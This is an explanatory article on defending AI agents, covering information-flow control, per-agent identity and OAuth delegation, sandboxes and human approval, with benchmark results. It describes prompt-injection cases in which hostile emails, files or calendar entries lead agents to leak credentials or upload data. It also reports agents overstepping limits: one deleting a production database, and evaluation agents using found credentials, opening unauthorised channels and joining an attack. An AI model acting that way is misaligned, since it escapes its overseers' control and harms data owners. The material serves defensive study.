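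Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes two more prototypes built with GitHub. GitHub's MCP server can now label the files and reports it returns, and Copilot CLI, a command-line coding agent, can check those labels before it acts. So far the check covers only selected GitHub tools. Microsoft doesn't report how many attacks these prototypes have stopped in companies, or how much legitimate work they have blocked.

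The same article gives an example with no attacker. Alex asks an agent to deal with his unanswered email. Priya has sent him a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see it yet, has written to ask about it. An agent that has read both messages might include the sales figures in its reply to Marco. Only Alex could read both messages, so the software requires his approval before sending the reply. A model trained to resist hostile instructions might not catch the problem, because Marco's question isn't hostile.

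*INFUSE* (2026) reported less encouraging results from tests of agents that work through a command line, using five models and 200 combinations of attack and task for each defence. One defence was a simplified version of CaMeL that set its policy from the trusted request alone and blocked commands that violated that policy. Another was adapted from Progent, a system that limits which tools an agent may call and with what values. Neither measurably improved security, but a defence built into the model did. *INFUSE* did not test the full CaMeL system and limits its conclusion to its own adaptations.

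The result is still plausible, because a command line is a single tool that can do almost anything. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an agent that has committed itself to two harmless commands, one to find files and one to move them. Hostile text could still get it to find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive. The evidence for these designs is therefore much better for agents with a few specific tools, such as the support agent, than for coding agents like those that deleted the Replit and PocketOS databases.

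### Plans that depend on what the agent reads

Many useful requests require the agent to read data before it can tell what to do. For example, a model can't plan how to complete a user's to-do list if it isn't allowed to see the list. In AgentDojo's banking environment, several tasks involved reading a file and following the instructions in it. FIDES blocked most of these tasks, as intended, because an attacker would also put instructions in a file.

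Labels can also spread too far. Microsoft concedes that once an untrusted bug report enters the conversation, everything after it in that run is untrusted unless someone removes the report. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) objects that FIDES treats a path from a source to an action as strong evidence that information travelled along it, without checking whether the text influenced the model's decision. A 2026 survey, *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, concludes that designers still need principled rules for safely relaxing labels.

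The defenders' best reply is that critics rely on an unfair comparison. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, point out that many real agents ask a person to approve every consequential action. Benchmarks let the undefended agent take these actions without approval but count a task as failed if FIDES blocks one. A fairer test would let both agents ask for approval and count how often each does.

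On that test FIDES does much better. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an ordinary agent that asked for approval before each consequential action needed 48.2 approvals over the tasks it completed, while FIDES needed 18.8 with a similar completion rate. When nobody was available to approve actions, the ordinary agent completed 24.3% of tasks and FIDES completed 50.1%. Kolluri and colleagues also built Prudentia, a version of FIDES that gives the model the policies so it can plan around them, and it completed 59.1% without human approval.

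Prudentia can also prompt the user to approve a piece of text as trusted. If a benign email contains ten tasks, the user approves the email once instead of approving ten separate actions. This saves effort, but any instruction the user overlooks in the email also becomes trusted. The study assumed that people always catch malicious requests, but real users don't.

The argument is convincing for a bank or hospital that would otherwise require approval for each action. It is weaker where companies have already dropped that requirement, because a blocked task is then a real loss for users. Willison reports that Anthropic is confident enough in Claude Code's auto mode, which lets the agent proceed with fewer approvals, to make it the default on several plans.

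The retailer could recover some flexibility by having a quarantined model sort each email into a fixed list of request types, each with a prepared plan. An attacker could then choose among the plans but not create a new one, so a plan that changes an account's email address would still be open to abuse.

### Writing and maintaining policies

Someone has to decide which data is trusted and what each tool may do with it. Microsoft says that to add a new MCP server to its experimental system, a developer must define the format of each tool's results, write a function that carries labels from the tool's inputs to its outputs, and write or choose a policy. A company with dozens of connectors would have to do this for hundreds of tools, and repeat some of it whenever a supplier changes a tool.

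Microsoft's released version of FIDES treats unlabelled data sources as trusted and public, so forgetting to label a connector creates a security gap without any warning. This default contradicts Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to start from no access. Microsoft has asked developers whether it should reverse the default.

Defenders reply that a few general policies can cover many tools and situations. Costa and colleagues covered all of AgentDojo's tools with three policies, and Kolluri and colleagues say that two basic policies are enough for most practical situations. Microsoft adds that software can infer cautious labels from descriptions that MCP tools already supply, such as whether a tool only reads data or can destroy it. A supplier might describe its tool wrongly, but a rough automatic label is better than none.

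Labelling data is harder in practice than in the benchmark. Costa and colleagues marked a type of data as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it. That was a reasonable way to get a clear baseline, but a company has no list of the attacks it will face. It has to judge whether, for example, the delivery notes in its customer database could contain text written by a stranger.

### Time and money

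CaMeL makes extra calls to a quarantined model, runs an interpreter, and has the privileged model rewrite the program after an error. *ToolFence* found CaMeL significantly slower than defences that only filter text or change the prompt. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) compared several defences but left CaMeL out of its larger benchmark because running it on so many tasks would have been impractical.

Savings elsewhere offset some of this expense. Microsoft notes that when FIDES hides a long document from the main model, the deployer pays for a second model call but no longer pays for the main model to process the document. The second model can be small and cheap because it only has to extract or summarise text.

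Kolluri and colleagues also tested Prudentia on WASP, a benchmark in which agents use copies of GitLab and Reddit through a browser. Prudentia stopped every attack, needed about as many steps as an undefended agent and usually completed more tasks. With o3-mini on the Reddit copy, for instance, the completion rate rose from 25.0% to 58.3%, because the hostile text never reached the planning model and so couldn't distract it. However, the ordinary tasks were very simple, requiring the agent only to post a comment or upvote a post. A deployer whose agent does similarly routine work might lose little performance in exchange for the added security, but one who needs long plans that the agent revises as it goes should expect to lose more.

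### Errors that the policy allows

A policy can only block actions it was written to forbid. In the example of the schedule sent to the boss, a hostile calendar entry can rewrite the email without changing the plan. Costa and colleagues did not count an attack as successful if it only altered text, without changing any actions or leaking confidential data. That matches the guarantee FIDES offers, but a manager who bases a decision on a falsified summary has still been attacked.

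The model can also make a mistake on its own. In one AgentDojo task, the user asked the agent to change his password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent saw a large payment, judged it suspicious and changed the password without opening the payment's description. FIDES allowed the change because the amount and date were trusted data.

Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that information-flow control can replace human approval as a defence against attackers, but not as a check on a model that misunderstands its task. Such control would probably not have saved Lemkin's database on Replit, because no untrusted text was involved. It might well have prevented PixelLeak if the software had labelled the screenshots as private and checked the upload tool.

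Costa and colleagues suggest a stricter policy for sensitive tools, which requires both the decision to call the tool and every value in the call to be trusted. At the retailer, this would stop the support agent from putting any address from an email into a customer's account. It would also block address changes that honest customers request by email, because their emails carry the same untrusted label as an impostor's.

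## Giving each agent its own identity and narrow permissions

The retailer's software can't tell an honest customer's email from an impostor's because neither comes with proof of who sent it. Specialists in identity and access management, the branch of security concerned with who may use which systems, would start by requiring that proof. They want the customer database to identify which agent is making a request, on whose behalf and for what task, and to refuse anything beyond that.

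Companies commonly run software that signs employees in, issues them access tokens and cancels the tokens when they leave. If agents can use this software too, a company can limit the agents' access without retraining a model or adding an interpreter like CaMeL's.

### NIST's ten tenets

NIST opened its agent-identity project in February 2026 with the concept paper by Booth and colleagues. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity programme, later said standards are normally much more mature when the agency starts such work, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. NIST received about 650 emailed responses, most with dozens of pages of attachments.

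*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, a 27 October 2026 post by Harold Booth and three co-authors, sets out ten principles drawn partly from those responses. The project's title now has "SI" instead of "AI" because an executive order of September 2026 requires federal agencies to say "super intelligence". The table uses Biometric Update's summary of the main requirements, groups them by purpose and applies them to the fictional retailer.

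| Purpose | What the tenets require | At the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | A separate identity for each agent, traceable to whoever launched it | The support agent stops using the older program's service account |
| Limited access | Minimal, temporary and revocable permissions | The agent gets a token for one address change, which expires in minutes |
| Control of decisions | A firm separation between what the agent may do and what it decides to try, with human involvement when the stakes rise | Fixed rules at the database decide whether a change goes through, and an employee approves large refunds |
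| Evidence | A tamper-evident record that the agent cannot alter | The log is on a system the agent cannot write to |

A company should decide how strictly to apply the tenets based on the risk of the agent's transactions, its environment, and the data and tools it can use. For example, they can be applied less strictly to an agent that sorts mail than to one that issues refunds.

Separating permissions from the agent's own choices also has support outside government. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, tells customers to enforce security with deterministic controls outside the model's reasoning. AWS sells such infrastructure, but its advice matches David C's.

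NIST admits that current standards and technology don't fully meet every tenet, and it still has much of the work to do in its own project. It plans demonstrations for companies and consumers, followed by a practice guide with example systems built in its laboratory from commercial products. Until then, support for the tenets comes mostly from past incidents and experience with human accounts and ordinary software.

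The project also has a limited scope. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Input on AI Agent Identity Standards*, the concept paper excludes systems that only retrieve documents for a model to use in its answers. That exclusion may cover Copilot as it was at the time of EchoLeak, when it could read an employee's files but not send email.

### Why an agent should not inherit an employee's access

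Many companies use role-based access control, which attaches permissions to a job. For example, every support clerk can read customer records, and everyone in finance can approve payments. Administrators like it because they can review a few dozen roles more easily than thousands of individual permissions.

Employees tend to accumulate permissions as they change roles. Someone who moves from sales to returns to support may keep her old permissions because removing them takes effort and might interrupt her work. Security specialists call this entitlement creep or privilege creep. It does limited damage as long as she uses little of her access, works at human speed, and would hesitate if an email asked her to export the customer list.

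An agent that inherits her access does not have those informal limits. NIST warns that agents work far faster than people, try several paths to a goal and may use unexpected tools or data. The agent can still use a permission she has forgotten about, and so can anyone who is able to steer the agent.

Attribute-based access control grants or denies each request based on facts about the person or program making it, the data and the circumstances. The retailer could let the support agent read a record only if the customer has an open support ticket and lives in the region the agent serves. This is more precise than assigning a role, but it depends on accurate facts and well-written rules. If an outsider can open a ticket in a customer's name by sending an email, an open ticket is weak evidence that the customer asked for help.

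Task-based access control grants an agent permission for one piece of work and withdraws it afterwards. For example, the agent can change a delivery address only while it handles a particular request. The difficulty is that a person or program has to define the task and which permissions it needs.

A company can combine all of these, using a role to limit what the agent may ever do, attributes to determine which records it may access, and the current task to determine which permissions are active.

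### The intersection rule

When an agent acts for a user, it should be able to do only what the user, the agent and the task all allow. If U is the set of things the user may do, A the set the agent may do and T the set the task requires, the agent's effective access E is their intersection:

E = U ∩ A ∩ T

Suppose Ana, a supervisor at the fictional retailer, asks the support agent to change the delivery address on one customer's order. She has collected 40 permissions over the years. The agent has ten, and the task needs four: reading the message, reading the customer's record, changing the delivery address and sending a confirmation.

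| Limit | Ana | Agent | Task | Effective access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | 40 | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| Customer records | 200,000 | 60,000 | 1 | 1 |
| Largest refund | £500 | £100 | None | None |
| Duration | Until she leaves | 90 days | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |

An attacker who takes control of the agent during this task can reach one customer's record instead of 200,000. The attacker also can't issue a refund, although both Ana and the agent can at other times.

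The effective number of permissions can be lower than the smallest number in the row. It is four here only because all four are also on Ana's list and the agent's list. Ben, a trainee, has 12 permissions but may not change addresses. If he gives the agent the same task, only three remain. The agent can read the message and write a reply, but the database rejects the address change even though the agent itself has permission to make it. Hardy's compiler lacked this protection when it used its authority over the billing file for a user who had none.

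The result is more restrictive for requests that arrive by email. An unknown sender has no right to change anyone's account, so neither U nor the intersection contains any account changes. If a customer signs in first, U includes changes to her own account, and the agent can change only that account. The retailer's current setup does not use U. The agent gets its authority from the shared service account and its task from the sender's email, so only the agent's own permissions limit what an impostor can obtain.

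The rule can still fail if the company counts the wrong person as the user. When Ana tells the agent to deal with everything in the inbox, it can use her rights to act on an impostor's request. Limiting the agent to actions the sender is also allowed to take would prevent this, but the agent could then do very little with unauthenticated mail.

### How a token can name both the user and the agent

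The database can apply the rule only if it can identify both Ana and the agent. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), published by the OpenID Foundation, the standards body for OpenID Connect, observes that agents now often impersonate users, for example by operating a website through a browser. It recommends explicit delegation, in which the access token identifies both the user and the agent.

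According to *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), such a token should let an outside service verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that the agent has permission for the actions in question. The paper argues that the mechanism needn't differ much from the one that lets a calendar application read someone's appointments, but that agents call for more care because they act more autonomously.

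RFC 8693, an internet standard from 2020, describes a way to obtain a token of this kind, called OAuth token exchange. At the retailer, the exchange could run as follows:

1. Ana signs in to the company's authorisation server, the program that issues tokens. It gives the agent's application a token that identifies her.
2. The agent authenticates with its own credential and receives a token that identifies it.
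3. The agent sends both tokens back to the authorisation server. Hers is the subject token and its own is the actor token. The request also states which system the agent wants to use and which scope it needs.
4. The server checks that both tokens are valid and that company policy lets this agent act for Ana. It then works out which of the requested permissions to grant.
5. The server issues a new token for the customer database.
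6. The agent presents the new token to the database, which checks the server's signature, the expiry time, the intended recipient, the scope and both identities before it makes the change.

The main contents of the new token might look like this:

```
{
  "sub": "ana",
  "act": { "sub": "support-agent" },
  "aud": "customer-database",
  "scope": "delivery-address:write",
  "exp": 1797329100
}
```

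The "sub" field, short for "subject", identifies Ana, and "act" identifies the agent as the current actor. The "aud" field, short for "audience", identifies the system that should accept the token. The "exp" field gives the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970.

Token exchange supports the intersection rule but does not guarantee it. The standard leaves scope to the authorisation server's policy, so an overly permissive policy can grant everything the agent requests. The standard also permits impersonation, in which the new token identifies only Ana. Even when the token names both Ana and the agent, an older database that reads the subject field but not the actor field will treat the agent's request as hers.

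If the new token is a bearer token, a thief can still use it, but only for five minutes and for one kind of change. NIST also recommends Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, or DPoP. The agent signs each request with a private key, and the database rejects a token that arrives without a matching signature. In the Salesloft Drift theft, short-lived tokens bound to a key in this way would have been much less useful to the intruders, unless they had stolen the keys too.

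### Authorisation in the Model Context Protocol

MCP applies OAuth to the link between an agent and a connector. In MCP, the connector is called a server and the agent's application is called a client. Since June 2025, the protocol's authorisation specification has treated an MCP server that requires authorisation as a protected system that accepts tokens issued by an authorisation server.

Suppose the support agent needs to use an MCP server that handles the retailer's orders. Its client first calls the server without a token. The server rejects the call and returns the authorisation server's location. The client sends Ana there to sign in and approve the scopes, and its request specifies the MCP server that will receive the token. The authorisation server issues a token with that MCP server as its audience. The MCP server must check the audience on every request and reject any token issued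 for a different service.

The orders server may need to ask a courier company where a parcel is. The specification forbids the server from forwarding the token it received from the agent, so it has to obtain a separate token for the courier's system.

Forwarding the token would be simpler, but it would give the courier access to the retailer's orders server. A dishonest employee at the courier, or an intruder in its network, could then use the token to read other customers' orders. The courier would also have trouble telling who sent a request, because the token would identify the agent even though the orders server made the call. If services generally accepted one another's tokens, a malicious connector could collect its users' tokens and try them on every other service.

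These rules have gaps because MCP makes authorisation optional and its OAuth procedure is meant for servers that the client reaches over the web. A server running on the user's own computer normally takes its credentials from the environment, which is where a coding assistant found the live passwords it sent to an outside AI service.

NIST also points out a weakness in elicitation, a feature that lets an agent ask the user for more information during a task. An agent could use it to ask for a password and then impersonate the user. MCP's warning against requesting sensitive information this way doesn't prevent a malicious server from doing so.

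### Chains of agents

Ana's request may pass through several agents. The support agent could ask a second agent to check that the new address exists, and the second could call a third that belongs to a mapping company. At each handover, an agent could pass on more access than the next one needs.

The usual safeguard, attenuation, lets an agent pass on all or part of the authority it received, but no more. If the support agent holds four permissions, it might give the address checker only one, reading the new address. The mapping company's agent can then receive that permission or nothing. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that a model may choose the scope at each handover, while cryptography can prevent later agents from enlarging it. If the model chooses badly, an agent can therefore pass on more authority than the next one needs, but not more than it has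 itself. Transaction Tokens, a specification still in development, would carry these limits along the chain in a standard form.

An RFC 8693 token can also record the chain of agents. Its "act" field names the current agent, with earlier agents nested inside. But under the standard, the receiving system bases its decision on the user and the current agent, and treats earlier agents as information only. The database could therefore log that a request had come through an unreliable agent without refusing it for that reason.

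Even a perfect record does not settle who is responsible. If the support agent misreads a customer's email, the address checker approves the wrong address and a parcel disappears, the log shows what each program did, but not whether the retailer, the developer or the mapping company should pay. Speakers on a conference panel covered by Biometric Update pointed out that lawyers developed the existing body of law on delegation for human representatives such as estate agents. The critics are right that giving each agent an identity doesn't solve this problem, but it does provide evidence that any court or insurer would need and that is often lost when agents share accounts.

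Revoking access is also harder in a chain. Cancelling Ana's authorisation should stop agents from working for her, but the address checker may also be working for Ben. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes VERA, a system that treats the handovers as a network and can cancel one link in it. A shared agent keeps its access as long as at least one independent path of authorisation to it remains valid. The cancellation must reach every system involved quickly, because an agent can do a lot in the meantime.

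Revoking agents' access is not yet routine. The report from a May 2026 NIST workshop on AI incidents, attended by more than 400 people, lists credential revocation among the areas that need more attention, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. Participants also warned that disconnecting one computer may not contain an agent that can reach many services. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, says companies have a procedure for departing employees but none for agents, which can keep their access after they are no longer needed.

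### Can anyone define a task's permissions in advance?

Minimum access is easy to set for the support agent's address change because the retailer knows which steps it involves. Booth and colleagues' doubt about setting minimum access for an unpredictable program applies more to open-ended requests. An agent asked to "find out why sales fell in March" might need the order database, the advertising accounts, the complaints inbox or a source nobody anticipated.

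*Progent* (2025) proposes software that sets permissions for each request. It sits between the model and its tools and checks every tool call against a list of rules. A rule can allow a tool only under certain conditions, for example by letting the agent change the delivery address of customer 4711 but no other customer. It can also specify what happens if the software blocks a call. The company can write general rules that always apply, and a language model can then read the user's request and add rules for that task.

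Permissions can also change during the task. After a tool returns a result, the model checks whether the agent now needs different access and, if so, rewrites the rules. For example, an agent investigating sales might gain access to the complaints inbox after the order data suggested that a product was faulty.

This flexibility reintroduces the original problem. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile instructions in a tool result may lead the update mechanism to loosen the rules. For example, an impostor could email the retailer claiming that the verification team requires a change of login address, and the model might then add permission to make that change. The paper also notes that Progent checks only tool calls, so it does not address attacks on the text the agent writes. Rules written by people are more predictable but prone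 to error, although Progent includes tools that look for badly formed and overlapping rules.

The intersection rule suggests a partial answer. If a model may adjust T but not U or A, someone who deceives it can widen the task only as far as the user's and the agent's fixed permissions allow. At the retailer, a deceptive email could not give an agent permission to change login addresses if the agent's fixed permissions excluded it. This helps only if the company has set the agent's limits narrowly.

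There is little direct evidence from 2026. The adapted version of Progent brought no measurable improvement in the *INFUSE* tests, but it was guarding command-line agents, so that result is weak evidence about an agent with a short list of specific tools.

Other proposals try to make permissions more precise. An ordinary scope such as "write to customer records" covers every customer. Rich Authorization Requests, an extension of OAuth that NIST recommends considering, let a client ask for a narrower permission, such as "change the delivery address on order 815". The agent can start with read access and request further permissions as it needs them, so the company doesn't have to predict everything the task will require. But someone must still decide whether to grant each request, and an employee who always has to do this may soon approve everything.

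The limits on an agent's access are often clear enough for common tasks. Help Net Security's *Most consumers aren’t ready to let AI agents shop unsupervised* (2026) gives the example of an agent that needs only shipping information to check a delivery's status but needs further permission to change the address. A company can define such limits for its ten most frequent tasks and keep the agent away from the rest until the company has learned more. The company loses some of the flexibility it bought the agent for, but a support desk that mostly handles address changes, refunds and late parcels may not need it.

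### When a correctly identified agent does harm

A reader of NIST's August post objected that permissions limit what an agent can access but not what it does with that access. Dominic Forrest of iProov, which sells identity checks, raised a similar concern that an agent can present a valid credential when nobody has verified the specific action it intends to take. At ServiceNow, the agent that could create administrators was an authorised part of the platform, so giving it a unique name would not have made its powers safe.

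The agent may not stay within its permissions either. NIST concedes that even a strictly limited agent might increase its access by exploiting a vulnerability or finding left-behind credentials. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation found working credentials for Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and passed access information to one another, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents*. About 1,200 agents that should have worked in isolation set up an unauthorised channel, and around 700 joined the attack.

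Those agents were taking a test of hacking ability, so their behaviour is a poor guide to what a customer-support agent will do. But it shows why narrow permissions are not enough if an agent can find other people's credentials. It also strengthens the case for credentials that expire quickly and work only for their rightful holder, since an agent that finds one can't do much with it.

The earlier incidents give a mixed verdict on how much a separate, narrow identity would help:

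- On Replit, an identity without the right to delete production data would have stopped the agent from erasing Lemkin's database, whatever the model had decided.
- In the PixelLeak case, separate identities that could not create public repositories or upload to them would have blocked the workaround.
- In the EchoLeak demonstration, limiting Copilot to the files relevant to the employee's question would have reduced the possible leak but not prevented it.
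- On Instagram, the missing proof concerned the customer, and a better identity for the assistant would not have supplied it.

Giving each agent its own identity and narrow permissions works best for blocking access that the agent never needed. When a harmful action looks just like the agent's normal work, the separate identity mainly helps investigators afterwards.

Permissions can also restrict combinations of actions. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes Bounded Agents, a system that tracks a session's history and budgets and rejects prohibited sequences. The retailer might let its agent read an order and send an email but forbid it from both changing a login address and starting a password reset in the same session. It could also cap the agent at 20 address changes an hour, so that a systematic mistake would harm 20 customers instead of thousands before someone had to look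 into it.

### Extending old standards or replacing them

Security researchers disagree about whether OAuth and related standards can support all this. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) calls them "fundamentally inadequate" for large systems of interacting agents, because their designers had human users and unchanging programs in mind. The Kantara Initiative, a digital identity industry group, had planned to extend its risk framework to agents but concluded that agents needed a separate one. An agent may exist for seconds, and its operator can make many copies of it. Its abilities can also grow while its permissions stay the same, which Kantara calls "identity drift".

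According to Galluzzo, most of those who wrote to NIST prefer to adapt existing standards. Companies already understand these standards, and specialists have spent years finding their flaws. A new system would have to go through the same process while agents were already in use. SPIFFE, a standard that NIST favours, already gives short-lived programs their own cryptographic identities, so an agent's short lifespan is not in itself a reason to create a new standard.

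The case for adapting existing identity systems is strong inside a single company, because it controls the agents, the authorisation server and the databases. But the OpenID Foundation (2026) told NIST in March that people expect more detailed control than current identity systems can deliver. In a survey by Okta, which sells identity software, more than three-quarters of North American developers and senior leaders said their companies were running or building AI agents or autonomous systems. Only 22.1% of those companies were moving as fast as they had intended, and respondents blamed a shortage of engineers and identity systems that could not support agents.

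The critics have a stronger case when agents cross company boundaries. A retailer does not issue the identity of a customer's shopping agent or control how it runs. The retailer may also be unable to tell the agent from the customer, particularly if she has given it her password. The FIDO Alliance, which develops alternatives to passwords, is working on credentials that tie an agent to its user. NIST describes this as an early effort and expects customers to keep sharing their passwords with agents until the secure method is easier.

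## Sandboxes and human approval

Even an agent with its own identity and narrow permissions can misuse the access its task requires. A company can confine the agent to a sandbox, where its mistakes do little damage, or require a person's approval before it does anything risky. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has used both. At launch, it could read files freely but had to ask before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, approval fatigue set in within weeks, as users paid less attention to each request the more requests they saw. In October 2025, Anthropic added a sandbox so that the agent would need to ask less often.

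### How a sandbox works

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes two limits that the operating system enforces. The file limit lets the agent change files only in the project folder. The network limit blocks direct internet access and sends the agent's requests through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks each destination against an allowlist and asks the user about any new site. Both limits also apply to every script or program the agent starts, and they don't depend on what the model has read or decided.

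Each limit is weak without the other. Suppose a programmer at the retailer downloads a software package that contains hostile instructions. With only a file limit, the agent could read a secret key and send it to the attacker. With only a network limit, it could alter a file that an unconfined program will later run, and that program could contact the attacker. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* tells companies to block changes to configuration files even inside the project folder, because other software may act on them outside the sandbox.

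An attacker also can't steal a credential from an agent that never had it. In the web version of Claude Code, the agent holds only a limited credential for a proxy. When the agent uploads code, the proxy checks that the code is going to the right branch of the repository and then adds the real GitHub token.

An ordinary sandbox shares the computer's kernel, the core of its operating system, so a flaw in the kernel could let a program escape. A virtual machine has its own kernel and behaves like a separate computer. Anthropic chose a virtual machine for Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, because many of its users can't read commands well enough to approve exceptions. It can access little beyond the folder the user has selected, and the user's credentials stay outside the virtual machine.

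This stronger isolation has drawbacks. A company's security software can't monitor activity inside the virtual machine, so administrators have to review exported logs afterwards instead of watching live. In early versions, a failure at startup also made Cowork unusable. Anthropic responded by moving the agent's main loop out of the virtual machine and keeping only code execution inside.

In Anthropic's internal use, sandboxing cut the number of permission prompts by 84%. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, also does most of its work inside a sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use, of which 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 needed a decision. These figures measure interruptions and don't show how much harm was prevented.

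### Harm through a permitted route

Cowork's allowlist had to include Anthropic's own service, because the product can't work without it. Someone outside the company showed that a hostile file in the user's folder could make the agent upload other files to an attacker's account on that service. The proxy let the data through because the destination was approved. Anthropic then changed the proxy to accept only requests carrying the session's own token. Anthropic concluded that adding a site to an allowlist permits everything anyone can do through that site, as EchoLeak had also shown with Microsoft Teams.

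The retailer's support agent has a more basic version of this problem. The retailer could run it in a flawless virtual machine that connects only to the support mailbox and the customer database. An impostor could still ask the agent to change the email address on someone's account, and the agent could do so through its permitted tool. The damage would occur in the database, outside the sandbox. Containment therefore works best for agents that produce code or documents, which someone can inspect before using. It offers much less protection when the agent's job is to change other systems.

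A sandbox can stop harm that a human reviewer might miss. In a February 2026 exercise, a researcher at Anthropic emailed an employee a prompt that looked like a routine task but included an instruction to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude Code sent them in 24 of 25 runs. Filters that look for departures from the user's wishes could not detect the problem, because the instruction came from the user. An approval prompt might also have failed, because the researcher had already deceived the person who would have answered it. Limits on which files the agent could read and which network addresses it could reach would have blocked the theft.

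Agents under test in 2026 also reached systems outside their intended boundaries, so a company can't assume that its own sandbox will always hold.

### Ways of asking for approval

In the simplest design, the agent asks a person to approve every action. This gives the person the most chances to intervene but also the most prompts, nearly all of them for harmless actions.

A company can instead sort actions by risk. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a three-stage gate. The software first blocks anything on a list of forbidden actions, then allows anything on a list of safe ones, and sends the rest to a person. The lists depend on whether someone can undo an action and how much damage it could do. OpenAI (2026) uses a similar scheme when its own engineers work with Codex. Codex may view proposed code changes without asking, but it needs approval to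 contact an unfamiliar website, and some sites are off limits. Administrators set requirements that engineers can't override.

Software has to enforce such rules. The survey *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) includes a category of systems that rely on the agent to try to comply. Lemkin's database on Replit had no other protection.

In another design, the user approves a plan before the agent starts. Users seem to take this more seriously than approving individual actions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), they reject 39% of plans but only 3% of action requests. Some of the difference may arise because users reject safe plans they dislike. A plan also can't cover what the agent discovers later, so a company still needs a rule for departures from it.

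In the fourth design, a second model decides which actions to allow. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tool calls. The agent therefore can't persuade the classifier to approve an action, and hostile text in a web page doesn't reach the classifier directly. A quick first check errs towards blocking, and the classifier reasons at length only about actions that this check flags. If it blocks an action, the agent can look for a safer way to do the task.

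### Do reviewers catch harmful actions?

Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and in August 2026 it reported 97%. A high acceptance rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because if 97% of requests were safe, a perfect reviewer would accept 97% of them. To find out whether users are paying attention, researchers have to plant harmful requests and count how many are approved.

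Anthropic tested human approval with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) rejected. Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. It missed only six that testers had caught, so requiring approval from both the tester and the classifier would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943.

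The experiment is good evidence that people stop reading prompts, but it probably exaggerates how careless they are at work. The testers had no code of their own to protect, and Anthropic was testing a feature it wanted to make the default. The experiment also compared the classifier with typical reviewers rather than careful ones.

An approval prompt may also lack the information a reviewer needs. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. A hostile note leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a report. The agent later asks to send the report to the auditor, who is an approved recipient. A reviewer who sees only that request has no reason to refuse it.

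One study tested four kinds of approval prompt on 80 volunteers, each of whom judged six legitimate and six unsafe requests. Showing the user's original instruction and the agent's full history substantially reduced unsafe approvals. A version that linked the relevant steps and stated their combined effect reduced them further, but the study was too small to show that the extra improvement was real. People took about twice as long with either detailed version as with an ordinary prompt.

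In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people who did not work in software supervised an assistant through a simulated day. The study took them about 11 minutes on average. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. Some participants decided on every action, others decided only on actions a model referred to them, and a third group wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. The rules could say "allow", "ask" or "never", and people chose "ask" 81% of the time. They then approved most of the unrequested actions they were asked about.

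| Study | What reviewers received | Unsafe or unrequested actions they approved |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | An ordinary command prompt | 86.4% |
| Hossain and colleagues | A short description of the action | 55.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues | The original instruction and full history | 32.5% |
| Hossain and colleagues | The same facts, with their combined effect | 24.2% |
| Yan | A prompt for every action | 40.3% |
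| Yan | A prompt when a model referred the action | 46.1% |
| Yan | A prompt when their own rule said "ask" | 66.8% |

The rates are not comparable between studies. Half of the requests in Hossain and colleagues' test were unsafe, so participants had more reason to be suspicious than an employee who sees one bad request in a thousand. Yan counted any unrequested action as overreach, including a call to the airport to confirm a flight. Most people in every group approved that call, and some may have welcomed it. Yan also added participants to the rule-writing group after the initial random assignment, which makes comparisons with that group less reliable.

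Reports from actual use support this. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without making its effect clear. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission checks bypassed. In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said they supervised an agent less as their confidence in it grew. One worried that close supervision would make them "more of a maintainer of AI" than a user.

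Reviewing an agent's finished work does not always catch its defects. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people overseeing coding agents. The participants ran tests and inspected the output, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied widely.

Human oversight can still help. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants used manipulative websites alone and then supervised an agent on similar tasks. According to Hossain and colleagues' summary, oversight improved avoidance of manipulation but narrowed participants' attention and required more mental effort. This suggests reserving people's attention for a few decisions they can understand.

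### How far to trust a second model

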